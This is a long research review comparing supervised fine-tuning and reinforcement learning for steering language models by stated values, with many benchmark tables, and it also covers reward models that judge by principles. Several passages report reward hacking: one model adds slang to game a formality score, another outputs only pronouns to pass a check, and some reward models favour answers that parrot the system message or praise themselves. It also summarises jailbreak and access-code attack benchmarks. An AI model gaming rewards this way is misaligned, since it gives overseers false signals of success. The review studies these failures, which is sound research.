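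A further test used requests to change both qualities at once, either in the same direction or in opposite directions. Training included no such requests.

| Average side effects | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Both qualities in the same direction | 0.216 | 0.322 |
| Qualities in opposite directions | 0.330 | 0.317 |
| Gap | 0.114 | 0.005 |

The gap narrowed mainly because the model got worse at the easier requests, while side effects on requests for opposite changes fell by only 0.013. Chang and colleagues take the smaller gap as a sign that the model had learned to control the two qualities more independently, which may be true. But before training, the model tended to make texts harder and more formal together, which probably helped when a user wanted both. Training seems to have weakened this tendency without making the model much more precise.

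The sample rewrites show both real skill and gaming. One request was to make a text more formal but easier to read. The untrained model used longer words and kept the long sentences, which raised the reading level from about grade 6 to grade 13. The trained model also used longer words, but it kept the grade near 6 by cutting the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5, which is a sensible way to meet both goals.

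In another sample, the user wanted a news story to be less formal. The trained model changed "thrust into the limelight" to "totally getting roasted" and added many adverbs and interjections, which the formality formula counts as informal. Interjections rose from 0.1% to 7.4% of the words. These additions also lengthened the average sentence from 23 to 33 words, which raised the reading grade from 9.9 to 12.6.

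This experiment gives clearer evidence of steering than the Janus scores do, since improving a text's general quality doesn't raise its score unless the text also gets closer to the goal. However, like the Janus test, it uses the same measure to train the model and to grade the result. The researchers checked their formulas against a language-model judge on rewrites from the untrained model, and the two agreed about the direction of change 73% of the time for both reading difficulty and formality. After training against the formulas, a model may find changes that affect the scores more than they affect how the text seems to a reader. The researchers also didn't train a version on demonstrations of good rewrites, so the results don't show whether imitation would have worked as well.

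### Following a preference and getting the answer wrong

A model can also follow a stated value and still give a false answer. Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* by pairing each of about 7,200 multiple-choice questions with a preference that shouldn't affect which option is correct, such as "I prefer answers that provide context and background information."

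One question asks how many times a cat can die. A model correctly chose "only once" when it was given no style preference. When the reader asked for a particular style, the model answered in that style but wrongly chose "A cat has nine lives", illustrating the saying with a cat that survives a fall, a fight and a near miss with a car.

The table covers questions that each model answered correctly with no preference to follow. The first three columns of figures show its results with one relevant preference. The last column shows how often it answered wrongly with five irrelevant ones, such as a liking for vegan skincare.

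| Model | Answer became wrong | Preference not followed | Either failure | Became wrong with irrelevant preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.0% | 0.6% | 5.4% | not reported |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 5.6% | 4.4% | 9.0% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 16.8% | 7.6% | 20.9% | 20.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 26.3% | 12.4% | 33.8% | 20.6% |
| Janus 7B | 21.9% | 19.5% | 34.6% | 44.1% |

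Janus failed to follow the preference more often than Mistral 7B Instruct, although its training was meant to teach this. Okite and colleagues give its failure rate as 16% in their text and 19.5% in their table, both higher than Mistral's. They conclude that simple fine-tuning on preference data doesn't produce robust models.

That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows. Janus was fine-tuned from pretrained Mistral 7B v0.2, so Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 is a related model, not Janus before fine-tuning. The test also puts one short preference into a stock system message, which is not much like the persona paragraphs Janus was trained on. For comparison, the judge also saw the answer each model gave without the preference. If Janus gives context and examples by default, an answer that fits the preference may look like one that ignored it.

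The rate at which answers became wrong also doesn't count answers that became right. Okite and colleagues report a second figure, which takes the questions answered correctly in at least one condition and gives the share that were not correct in both. For Janus it is 45.9%. Suppose Janus gets 100 questions right without a preference. About 78 of them stay right with one. Those 78 are 54.1% of the questions it got right in either condition, which makes about 144 in all, so Janus got about 122 right with the preference. The same calculation gives 86 for Mistral. A relevant preference made Janus unstable, but it answered more questions correctly overall, perhaps because its training prompts had always described a reader.

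Irrelevant preferences are a more serious problem for Janus. They doubled the rate at which its correct answers became wrong, while the other three models with reported results changed much less. This matters in practice because users often keep one set of preferences for every conversation. The Multifaceted Collection may explain the result. GPT-4 Turbo wrote every value in it to suit the request, so Janus was not trained on examples where part of the system message didn't apply. If so, a developer could address this by adding irrelevant values to the training messages and keeping the answers unchanged.

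Other experiments suggest that the loss of accuracy isn't specific to Janus. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested system messages that tell a model to act as an expert. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with a short one and 66.3% with a long one. Long personas helped with writing and extracting information, where style and format matter more. Across the six models tested, those with more training to follow system prompts tended to lose more accuracy on MMLU and gain more on safety tests. The models differed in other ways too, so this is only a hint that making a model more responsive to system messages can also make it easier to distract. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) reports factual errors from another form of personalisation, in which the model draws on a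 user's history instead of a stated preference.

Okite and colleagues reduced the damage without training by having the model answer the question before seeing the preference, then edit its answer to suit the preference if it is relevant. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share of correct answers that became wrong fell from 5.6% to 1.1%. For Janus, the share fell to 5.2%, but 87.4% of the edited answers failed to follow the preference. Janus had learned to write a new answer for a described reader, and that skill apparently did not extend to revising an answer it had already written.

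## Which method carries over to instructions it was not trained on

No study directly compares the two methods on open-ended values they were not trained on. The closest studies use rules that a program can check, multiple-choice questions with an answer key, or preferences that users reveal in conversation. Success on these may not extend to a value such as "assume no background knowledge", which has no answer key.

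Instructions also differ in how new they are to the model. A model trained to obey "use no capital letters" might then be given the same rule with a new request, a rule about length, or a policy on hacking advice. Chang and colleagues tested their model on requests to change two qualities at once, after training it to change each one separately.

### One model trained both ways

Zheng and colleagues come closest to a matched comparison on system messages. Their dataset, VerIH, has 7,192 pairs of a system message and a user request. Each system message sets a constraint, such as highlighting at least eight sections of the answer. For half the pairs, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the request to conflict with the constraint. In one rewritten request, a user who wants a five-step plan for a cheap, healthy meal also asks for no special formatting. A good answer gives the plan and still includes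 the highlights.

In reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B reasoned about each pair of system and user messages, wrote an answer and received a score from a program that checked whether the answer met the system message's constraint. Its prompt included a hint to think about how the two messages relate and to prioritize the system message if they conflict.

To make training data for the SFT versions, the researchers had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, write reasoning and answers several times for each of the same prompts. They built two sets of 60,000 examples from these, one limited to answers that passed the checks. They then trained either all of Qwen3-8B's weights or only a small adapter. The table shows the percentage of items each version got right. The first two columns come from *IHEval*, and MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems.

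| Qwen3-8B | Conflicting instructions | Aligned instructions | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, with the hint | 46.5 | 89.0 | 80.9 | 93.4 |
| SFT, all weights, correct answers only | 65.3 | 84.4 | 67.9 | 75.8 |
| SFT, all weights, unfiltered answers | 62.4 | 85.6 | 68.7 | 79.2 |
| SFT, adapter, unfiltered answers | 66.4 | 84.5 | 78.3 | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 63.5 | 89.9 | 80.6 | 94.2 |

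SFT handled conflicting instructions as well as reinforcement learning did, and two of its three versions scored slightly higher. But SFT made the model worse at everything else tested. The model became less reliable at following system messages that the user didn't contradict, and full SFT lowered its mathematics scores by up to 18 points. The adapter reduced these losses but didn't eliminate them. Reinforcement learning taught the model the target skill without changing its other scores much.

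### Why it wasn't an even match

Qwen3-8B had already been trained to reason in one way, and SFT made it copy the reasoning of a much larger model from another company. That switch alone could explain much of the loss in mathematics. Zheng and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which would be SFT on Qwen3-8B's own correct answers.

The methods also used different amounts of data. SFT used 60,000 answers, while reinforcement learning ran for 600 steps with a batch of 128 and four answers per prompt, or about 300,000 scored answers if the batch size counts prompts. The data were noisy for both methods, since Claude judged that about one in eight of the rewritten requests didn't really conflict with the system message.

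This experiment's main limitation for this question is that its reward came from programs rather than a more fallible reward model. Even this reward could be earned without following the whole instruction. Zheng and colleagues also trained Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small Microsoft model, without letting it reason before answering. When a user asked it to shorten an advertisement and include at least five pronouns, it replied with only a list of five pronouns.

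### Policies that were absent from training

VerIH contains no safety examples, so Zheng and colleagues could test whether training on it carries over to safety by putting safety rules in the system message, including one against advice on building bombs. WildJailbreak contains both harmless requests and harmful ones that are disguised, for instance as a detective story. In TensorTrust, users try to steal or bypass an access code.

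| Qwen3-8B with safety rules | Disguised requests that got a harmful answer | Harmless requests answered | TensorTrust attacks that succeeded | Ordinary TensorTrust requests handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, with the hint | 64.1% | 99.2% | 49.1% | 86.8% |
| SFT, all weights, correct answers only | 46.2% | 96.8% | 51.1% | 82.6% |
| SFT, all weights, unfiltered answers | 35.8% | 94.0% | 42.5% | 79.8% |
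| SFT, adapter, unfiltered answers | 19.6% | 96.0% | 31.2% | 80.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 41.3% | 97.6% | 32.6% | 86.8% |

Both methods carried over to kinds of rules the model had not been trained on. Zheng and colleagues say that reinforcement learning gave the best overall trade-off, and it did keep the model more useful for ordinary requests. But SFT with an adapter was much better at defending against disguised harmful requests. The teacher, gpt-oss-120b, may have passed on some of OpenAI's safety training through its reasoning, in which case this result is due more to the teacher than to SFT.

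Reinforcement learning didn't help every model in the same way. After training, the share of ordinary TensorTrust requests that Phi-4-mini-reasoning handled rose from 33.3% to 71.7%, but the share of attacks that succeeded also rose, from 39.5% to 57.9%. The model had apparently become more willing to grant access to anyone.

Carry-over also depended on the training examples. When Zheng and colleagues left out the conflicting pairs and used the same number of aligned ones, Qwen3-8B's score on conflicts fell from 63.5% to 54.0%, and harmful answers to disguised requests rose from 41.3% to 58.0%. Phi's score on conflicts fell from 38.3% to 22.1%, barely above its 20.0% before training. So practice at following a system message doesn't by itself teach a model to keep following it when the user's request conflicts with it. SFT on the Multifaceted Collection may have the same weakness, because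 the dataset lacks such conflicts unless trainers add them, as Mu and colleagues did.

VerIH contains only single exchanges, but training Qwen3-8B on it raised the model's score on conflicting instructions in longer conversations from 40.6% to 84.5%. The score on conflicting instructions that involved tools rose much less, from 33.3% to 38.7%.

Zheng and colleagues also used OpenAI's Model Spec Evals, which test whether a model follows a written policy in realistic situations. Qwen3-8B complied 74.3% of the time by default, 86.6% with the policy and the hint in its prompt, and 89.7% with the same prompt after training, so most of the improvement came from the prompt. Zheng and colleagues did not test an SFT version on the longer conversations, the tool conflicts or the policy test.

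### Judging a situation by a stated value

In *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) compared the two methods on tasks closer to values. In the first dataset, Value Kaleidoscope, the model gets a situation, such as stealing food to feed orphans, and a value, such as the right to life and wellbeing. It has to say whether the value supports the act, opposes it, or could do either. In the second, OpinionQA, the model has to give the most common answer to a survey question within a group, such as American liberals.

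In reinforcement learning, the model wrote out its reasoning and then chose an option, receiving 1 point for the right option and 0 otherwise. One SFT version learned to give the option alone. Others learned to write reasoning first, from examples written by either people or GPT-4.1 mini. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Llama 3 8B, values | Llama 3 8B, opinions | Qwen2.5 7B, values | Qwen2.5 7B, opinions |
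|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompted to reason | 62.4 | 53.5 | 65.5 | 55.7 |
| SFT on the option alone | 77.1 | 67.7 | 78.8 | 69.4 |
| SFT on human reasoning | 78.7 | not tested | 79.4 | not tested |
| SFT on GPT-4.1 mini's reasoning | 76.9 | 65.8 | 76.1 | 66.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 81.1 | 72.3 | 81.3 | 70.2 |

Reinforcement learning scored highest in every column, about 1 to 5 points above the next best method. The Llama results are more reliable because both methods started from the same pretrained model. For Qwen, reinforcement learning started from the instruction-tuned version, while SFT started from the pretrained one.

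This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning helps a model apply a stated value, but it doesn't show whether the model can apply values it wasn't trained on. The researchers kept the test situations out of training but not the values, so a model could be trained to apply "autonomy" to hundreds of situations before the test. They also acknowledge that their method needs labelled examples from the same domain. Choosing an option is also very different from writing one, since a model that can pick the shorter of two answers when told to value concision may still be unable to write a short answer.

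Oddly, training on GPT-4.1 mini's reasoning made the model less accurate than training with no explanations at all. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan suspect the loss function is the cause. These explanations were 100 or 200 tokens long and the chosen option took only a few, so SFT mostly rewarded the model for copying the explanation. People's explanations were only 20 to 40 tokens long. If the same thing happens with system messages, SFT on long answers will teach general phrasing more strongly than the few words that reflect the requested value.

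### Working out a user's preferences from a conversation

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a much larger gap in *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues*. Their model reads a conversation one turn at a time, updates a written profile of the user, and answers using that profile. In reinforcement learning, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model compared each inferred preference with the known one and scored it for completeness, consistency and similar qualities. SFT trained their model to copy the known preferences.

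The table shows how well Qwen3-4B's answers matched the user, as a percentage.

| Turn of the conversation | Before training | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 | 20.1 | 23.1 |
| 2 | 30.9 | 21.2 | 43.3 |
| 3 | 24.9 | 34.4 | 63.7 |
| 5 | 29.7 | 57.5 | 76.9 |
| 10 | 36.8 | 65.8 | 83.5 |
| Average of all ten | 29.5 | 47.9 | 69.1 |

A Llama model with 3 billion parameters gave similar averages of 27.9, 50.1 and 67.6. The researchers argue that SFT suits the task poorly because preferences emerge gradually and some turns add nothing new.

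The turn-by-turn scores suggest another cause. The two methods are nearly level at the first turn, with SFT slightly ahead on Llama, and the gap opens once the model has to build on its own earlier guesses. During reinforcement learning, the model worked from the profile it had written at the previous turn. During SFT, the input always contained the correct profile, so the model never practised working from a flawed one. This is the compounding of errors that critics of imitation describe, and it may account for most of the difference here.

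A model that reads a system message faces less of this problem because the message states the preference outright. The problem could still arise within a long answer. If the model opens with code despite a request to explain the idea first, it has to recover from an opening that no demonstration contained.

### Ordinary post-training can make steering worse

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) asked whether the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant damages its ability to adapt. They gave models a task description and some examples, such as one person's survey answers, and had them predict that person's next answer. To do well, a model has to use what the prompt reveals about the person instead of giving its usual answer.

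One study compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Across 76 comparisons, the instruction-tuned version was significantly less accurate in 35 and more accurate in 7. On eight tests of general ability, it was less accurate in only 2 of 24 comparisons and more accurate in 8. So instruction tuning had made the models worse at departing from their usual answer, but it hadn't stopped them from learning from examples in general.

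Their remedy is plain supervised fine-tuning on varied data. They assembled over 90 tasks from more than 40 sources, each with a description and several outputs, and trained pretrained models to predict the outputs. The test tasks came from separate sources. On held-out multiple-choice tasks, the resulting models matched the pretrained ones in 10 of 15 accuracy comparisons, beat them in 3 and lost in 2. Qwen3-14B reached 44.3% after this training when predicting individual answers to a survey of values, compared with 41.1% for the pretrained model and 40.6% for the instruction-tuned one.

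This gives limited support to the idea behind Janus, that varied demonstrations keep a model responsive to its prompt. Sorensen and colleagues started from pretrained models, so they avoided the damage rather than repairing it. Their scores average over prompts with at least one example, whereas a system message often has only a description. The instruction-tuned models had been through their developers' full post-training process, so we can't tell from the results whether SFT, preference training or reinforcement learning caused the damage.

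### Forgetting, and whose answers the model learns from

SFT's loss of mathematical ability in the VerIH experiment fits a wider pattern. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, trying dozens of settings each for SFT and reinforcement learning. When models trained with the two methods were equally good at the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning had lost less of their other abilities.

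Their explanation is that many different policies can solve a task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the starting model. Under simplifying assumptions, and with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, they prove that it converges to

$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi}\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \quad \text{among policies that always succeed.}$$

Suppose a system message asks for the idea before the code. The starting model opens with a definition 30% of the time, an analogy 10% of the time, and code the other 60%. Reinforcement learning removes the responses that open with code and keeps the ratio of definitions to analogies, which gives 75% definitions and 25% analogies. The divergence from the starting model is $\log 2.5$, or about 0.92. Fine-tuning on responses from a teacher who always opens with an analogy would give 100% analogies, at a divergence of $\log 10$,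 or about 2.30. Both policies obey the message every time, but the fine-tuned one is much further from the starting model.

Jiang and colleagues describe an identity that makes the same point about individual examples. The SFT update for a demonstration $y^*$ equals a reinforcement-learning update with an unusual reward:

$$\nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}\{y = y^*\}}{\pi(y \mid x)}\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right].$$

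The reward is $1/\pi(y^* \mid x)$ for the demonstration and zero for every other answer. If the model would write the demonstration once in 1,000 tries, the reward is 1,000. SFT therefore pushes the model harder toward demonstrations it was less likely to write.

On the science questions, Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning caused less forgetting because it used the model's own answers or because it penalised wrong ones. A version trained only on the model's own correct answers forgot about as little as full reinforcement learning. SimPO, which contrasts right and wrong answers written by others, forgot about as much as SFT. The SimPO result is relevant to Janus, whose preference pairs also came from another model.

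Divergence from the starting model explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy task with handwritten digits, but 71% in language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, repeats the 96% figure as a general finding. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off as reinforcement learning itself, so the choice of answers mattered more than the algorithm.

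*RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on the same 100,000 prompts and reference answers. SFT trained the model to reproduce the reference answers, while reinforcement learning rewarded the model's own answers for being close to them in meaning, as measured by a separate embedding model. On AlpacaEval, a Qwen model won 26.3% of comparisons after reinforcement learning, 21.0% after SFT, and 30.7% after SFT followed by reinforcement learning. With another dataset, SFT lowered a Llama model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 33.0% to 23.1%, while reinforcement learning left it at 32.7%. SFT scored higher on coding, at 44.5% compared with 40.2% for reinforcement learning.

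Some of that forgetting may come from the learning rate. For Llama, it was 30 times higher in SFT than in reinforcement learning, so each update could change the model's weights much more.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) argues that many comparisons of this kind measure only whether a method preserves old abilities, not whether it teaches a skill that extends to new cases. This objection applies to VerIH because the methods differ most clearly there in mathematics, which Qwen3-8B could already do.

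The evidence that reinforcement learning handles new cases better is weaker than its reputation suggests. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, used a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. Face cards counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. During supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a Llama model's success rate under the changed rule rose to 17.5%, then fell to 9.0% as training continued. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 15.4%. A Qwen model peaked at 19.7% during SFT, fell to 17.1%, and returned to 19.7% after reinforcement learning. Stopping SFT early would have done as well or better, although the researchers could identify the best stopping point only by checking performance under the changed rule.

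Lin and colleagues used the same game and found that SFT adapted much better to new card values if the values had varied in training, as with the command names in Sokoban. In their strongest result, SFT with worked reasoning matched or beat reinforcement learning, but that reasoning came from the correct answers of a Qwen3-8B they had first trained on each task by reinforcement learning. SFT can evidently absorb what reinforcement learning has found, but it's less clear that it would have done as well without it.

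### Reward, own answers or reasoning?

Zheng and colleagues ran a version of their training with random rewards, which helps separate these causes. The model still reasoned and learned from its own answers, but the rewards carried no information. Its score on conflicting instructions fell from 46.5% before training to 41.1%, whereas training with real rewards raised it to 63.5%. So the model needed an informative reward to learn the skill this way. But SFT reached the same level by copying a teacher's answers, which suggests that good demonstrations supplied the information equally well. Filtering those answers with the same checks changed the score by only three points.

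Learning from its own answers is the more likely reason the model kept its general ability. Even when trained with random scores, Qwen3-8B got 77.7% on MMLU and 91.0% on MATH-500, well above both versions of full SFT. A developer could probably get much of this benefit without full reinforcement learning by sampling the model's own answers, discarding the bad ones and fine-tuning on the rest. Jeong and colleagues did something close to this with system messages, although they didn't compare forgetting with a version trained on another model's answers.

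Both methods used reasoning in VerIH, so reasoning can't explain the difference between them there. It explains some of the difference in the Value Kaleidoscope experiment, where adding human reasoning to SFT closed 1.6 points of the 4-point gap to reinforcement learning for Llama, and 0.6 points of the 2.5-point gap for Qwen. The rest could come from the reward, from training on the model's own answers, or from reasoning that suits the model better than a person's short note does.

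Reasoning seems to keep reinforcement learning from teaching a model to resist users even when it has no reason to. When Zheng and colleagues turned reasoning off in both training and testing, Qwen3-8B scored 45.3% on conflicting instructions, up from 25.1% without training or the hint, but its score on aligned instructions fell from 78.8% to 57.0%. A 14-billion-parameter version trained this way answered only 12.8% of harmless WildJailbreak requests.

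For stronger models, reasoning may leave little for either kind of training to add. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model, scored 42.9% on conflicting instructions without reasoning, 71.1% with reasoning, and 91.0% with both reasoning and the hint. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 92.5%. These instructions are rules with clear answers, and a model that reasons first can often identify which one applies. None of these experiments tested whether reasoning helps as much when the system message asks for warmth or for an explanation that a beginner can follow.

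## How well reward models judge by a stated value

When no program can check whether a response follows a value, reinforcement learning depends on a reward model to score it. If the reward model can't distinguish an explanation for beginners from one for experts, the policy won't learn the difference by training against it.

### The same answers in a different order

Most reward-model benchmarks pair a good answer with a worse one, so a reward model can do well on them by scoring general quality. Testing whether its scores depend on the stated value requires keeping the answers fixed, changing the value and checking whether the ranking changes.

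Zhou and Li (2026) built such a test in *RMGAP*. One example task is to define "armed robbery". One answer is terse and highly formal, and another is long and casual. A reward model should score the formal answer higher when the request is for a precise legal definition, and the casual one higher when the request is for an explanation at a community safety workshop for teenagers.

A judge of general quality gives each answer a single score. If it gives the formal answer 6 and the casual one 8, it picks the casual answer both times, which is right for the teenagers but wrong for the reader who wanted the legal definition. Any fixed pair of scores ranks the answers wrongly for one of the two requests, so better judgement of quality wouldn't help.

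A judge can also read the value and still fail. Let $q$ be an answer's general quality and let $f$ be 1 if the answer fits the stated value $p$ and 0 if it doesn't. A judge that weighs both might use

$$r(x,y,p) = q(x,y) + w\,f(x,y,p).$$

With the scores above, the formal answer ranks first for the legal request only if $6 + w > 8$, or $w > 2$. At a lower weight, the gap between the answers changes with the request, but their ranking stays the same.

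Zhou and Li had seven language models write four answers to each of 1,097 tasks, in styles that varied in qualities such as formality, length and technicality. They then had models write four versions of each request, each suited to a different answer. A judge that ignores the differences between requests ranks exactly half of the pairs of answers correctly, because each answer in a pair is the better one once. It also picks the best of the four answers exactly a quarter of the time.

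The best of 24 judges, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, got 70.0% of pairs right and picked the best of four answers 49.2% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a general language model with about 30 times as many parameters, scored almost the same when asked to rank all four answers, at 69.8% and 49.3%. But when Zhou and Li reworded each request twice without changing its meaning, Qwen3-235B gave the same ranking all three times in only 16% of cases, compared with 58% for Skywork. A policy trained against such a judge would get different rewards for the same answer depending on how the value was phrased.

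Language models wrote all the requests and answers, and the stated preferences cover only style. None of the 24 judges is a reward model built specifically to follow principles.

### Reward models trained to follow principles

*RewardAnything* introduced both a reward model of that kind and a benchmark for it, RABench. The researchers wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, and set 50 aside for the benchmark. For each combination of principle and request, ten language models wrote answers meant to follow the principle. Four other models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored and ranked the answers. An algorithm then kept the longest ranking in which every comparison had the support of at least three of the four judges. The benchmark contains the 1,002 rankings that two people then approved.

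RewardAnything, which is based on Qwen3-8B, ordered 81.9% of the pairs correctly. GPT-4.1 scored 82.5%, but it had helped write the answer key. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also helped and scored only 72.8%, so this isn't always an advantage. An older Skywork reward model with a fixed standard scored 63.0%.

The researchers also changed one part of the method at a time.

| Version | RABench accuracy |
|---|---|
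| RewardAnything, full method | 81.9% |
| Credit only for exact scores, not for nearly right ones | 78.2% |
| No reasoning before the judgement | 73.9% |
| Trained on pairs instead of whole rankings | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 71.3% |
| No principle in training or judging | 67.4% |
| SFT instead of reinforcement learning | 62.3% |

The model that never saw a principle still got 67.4% of the pairs right. RABench ranks each set of answers under only the principle they were written for, and a stronger model will tend to write an answer that is both better and more compliant. A reward model can therefore get many pairs right by judging general quality. The 14.5-point gap between 67.4% and 81.9% is a better measure of what reading the principle adds.

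The last row is relevant to the wider dispute because SFT made a judge worse than it was before training. *RewardAnything* attributes this to memorisation. SFT may also have taught the model to judge without reasoning first, because the training examples contained scores and rankings but apparently no reasoning. That can't be the whole explanation, since the version trained by reinforcement learning scored 73.9% even with its reasoning turned off.

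Supervised training can produce a good judge from different data. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, started from comments that people had written about 40,821 pairs of answers. A language model extracted principles from each comment, such as "clarity: yes" or "code readability: no", and had to cite the words that supported each one. The researchers kept a principle only if all the annotators of an answer had raised something similar, which reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B to say whether an answer satisfies a principle, and used its confidence as the reward:

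$$r(x,y,p) = \log P(\text{Yes} \mid x,y,p) - \log P(\text{No} \mid x,y,p).$$

They also trained a second judge, based on Qwen3-32B, that reasons before it answers. The table compares both judges with an ordinary reward model trained on the same prompts and answers without principles. The researchers' own benchmark, PrincipleBench, has 487 pairs on which three human annotators agreed. RM-Bench and JudgeBench mostly test whether a judge can recognise the correct answer.

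| Reward model | PrincipleBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLBFF, one-word judgement | 91.6% | 83.6% | 76.3% |
| RLBFF, with reasoning | 83.8% | 86.2% | 81.4% |
| Same prompts and answers, no principles | 89.5% | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| RewardAnything | 73.5% | 83.1% | 62.6% |

With 81.4%, the reasoning judge ranked first on JudgeBench's public ranking in September 2025. RewardAnything's paper reports 86.4% on RM-Bench, but Wang, Zeng and colleagues traced that figure to an averaging mistake. RewardAnything scored low on the other two tests partly because a model that compares two answers must pick the right one in both orders to be marked correct. On JudgeBench, it picked the better answer 77.1% of the time when that answer came first and 65.1% when it came second.

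Reading the principle raised the score on PrincipleBench by only 2.1 points, or about ten pairs. The benchmark's principles include clarity, accuracy, relevance and freedom from repetition, and a good answer usually has all of them. No two principles are opposites, so a judge of general quality does very well. RM-Bench gives better evidence that a principle can change a ranking. Its hardest pairs each contain a plain correct answer and a wrong one that is longer and better formatted. On these pairs, the one-word judge scored 80.5%, and the model without principles scored 64.2%.

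Reasoning helped RewardAnything on RABench, but the reasoning judge from *RLBFF* did worse than the one-word judge on PrincipleBench. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that models trained to reason about mathematics and code give too much weight to correctness and too little to qualities such as clarity.

They also trained a policy, Qwen3-32B, using their reasoning judge as the reward model. Its score on Arena Hard v2, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 when they used the reward model without principles. As in SALMON, they did not show the policy the principles, so the gain is evidence that its default behavior improved, not that it became more steerable.

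### Finding the value that matters

Users may state many preferences at once, and only a few will apply to a given request. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested in *EVALUESTEER* whether judges can pick out the relevant ones. They built 288 user profiles by pairing each of 18 sets of answers from the World Values Survey, an international poll, with each of 16 combinations of style preferences. A full profile contains about 200 value statements and four style statements. For questions such as whether family is important, GPT-4o wrote answers taking opposite positions, then rewrote them in different styles. The judge had to choose the answer that the user in the profile would prefer.

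Accuracy was above 99% when the prompt contained only the relevant preferences, but the best of six judges reached about 75% when it contained the full profile. The first figure is high partly because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 had judged perfectly in that condition. Still, the drop shows that a judge can apply a value when the prompt singles it out and miss the same value in a long list. Janus had similar trouble with irrelevant preferences, so this weakness isn't specific to reward models.

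Even without a profile, the judges favoured secular answers over traditional ones, and most favoured long, formal and difficult text. When one answer matched the user's values and the other matched the user's style, and nothing in the prompt indicated which mattered more, all six tended to choose the style match. The average gap was about 33 percentage points. The bias remained when the profile had only four statements of each kind, so it wasn't just that the values were hard to pick out among 200 statements. In terms of the formula above, the weight $w$ seems to be larger for some kinds of value than for others, and a policy trained against such a judge would probably learn to match a user's style more readily than their values.

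The value may also be missing from the judge's input. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 questions from different users, each with criteria for what that user wanted. One answer to each question meets the criteria and the other is designed to avoid them. Most of the reward models were given only the question and the two answers. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, scored between 72% and 76% depending on the subject. It scored between 98% and 99% when it was also given the user's criteria. Larger models weren't reliably better. On questions about society and culture, InternLM2 scored 75.0% with 7 billion parameters and 67.1% with 20 billion.

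The large gap mostly measures how hard it is to guess what a user wants, and is weak evidence of how well models judge by a stated value. The near-perfect scores are more relevant, though Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the answers, which may have made them easier for it to tell apart. The answers also differ slightly in general quality. Human raters gave the preferred ones about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others about 4.4, which helps explain how a judge that knows nothing about the user can get three quarters right.

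When Ma and colleagues added the user's past questions to the judge's prompt, accuracy fell. It recovered, and often passed the original level, when a separate model first turned that history into written criteria.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, found a related failure in reward models that learn a user's taste from examples of preferred and rejected answers. When they swapped the labels, so that the examples described a user with the opposite taste, the models kept their original judgement in 86% of the cases they had first judged correctly. The models did use the examples, which had greatly improved their accuracy on the training data. But the researchers suspect that they relied on shortcuts, such as the topics of a user's earlier questions, instead of on which answer the user had preferred. Reward models that judge by written principles avoid this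 problem, but they take a different shortcut.

### Rewarding answers that repeat the system message

When Lee and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with the Janus reward model, the reward model gave high scores to answers that directly paraphrased the system message. For the beginner who has never programmed, such an answer might begin, "Since you have never programmed, I will explain the idea before showing any code," and then show the code without explaining the idea.

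The training pairs probably encouraged this. Both answers in a pair are about equally good, so general quality is little help in telling them apart. But an answer written for a beginner is likely to echo the message with phrases such as "if you are new to programming". Counting such echoes is much easier than judging whether a beginner could follow the explanation, and on these pairs it would often give the same result.

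A reward model conditioned on a stated value can learn to favor responses that repeat the value's wording. An ordinary reward model can't learn this shortcut because its input contains no stated value. Showing the policy the same text best supports steering, but it also makes this kind of reward hacking easiest, because the policy can copy phrases from its prompt. SALMON's policy did not see the principles, and it learned other ways to raise its reward, such as praising its own answers.

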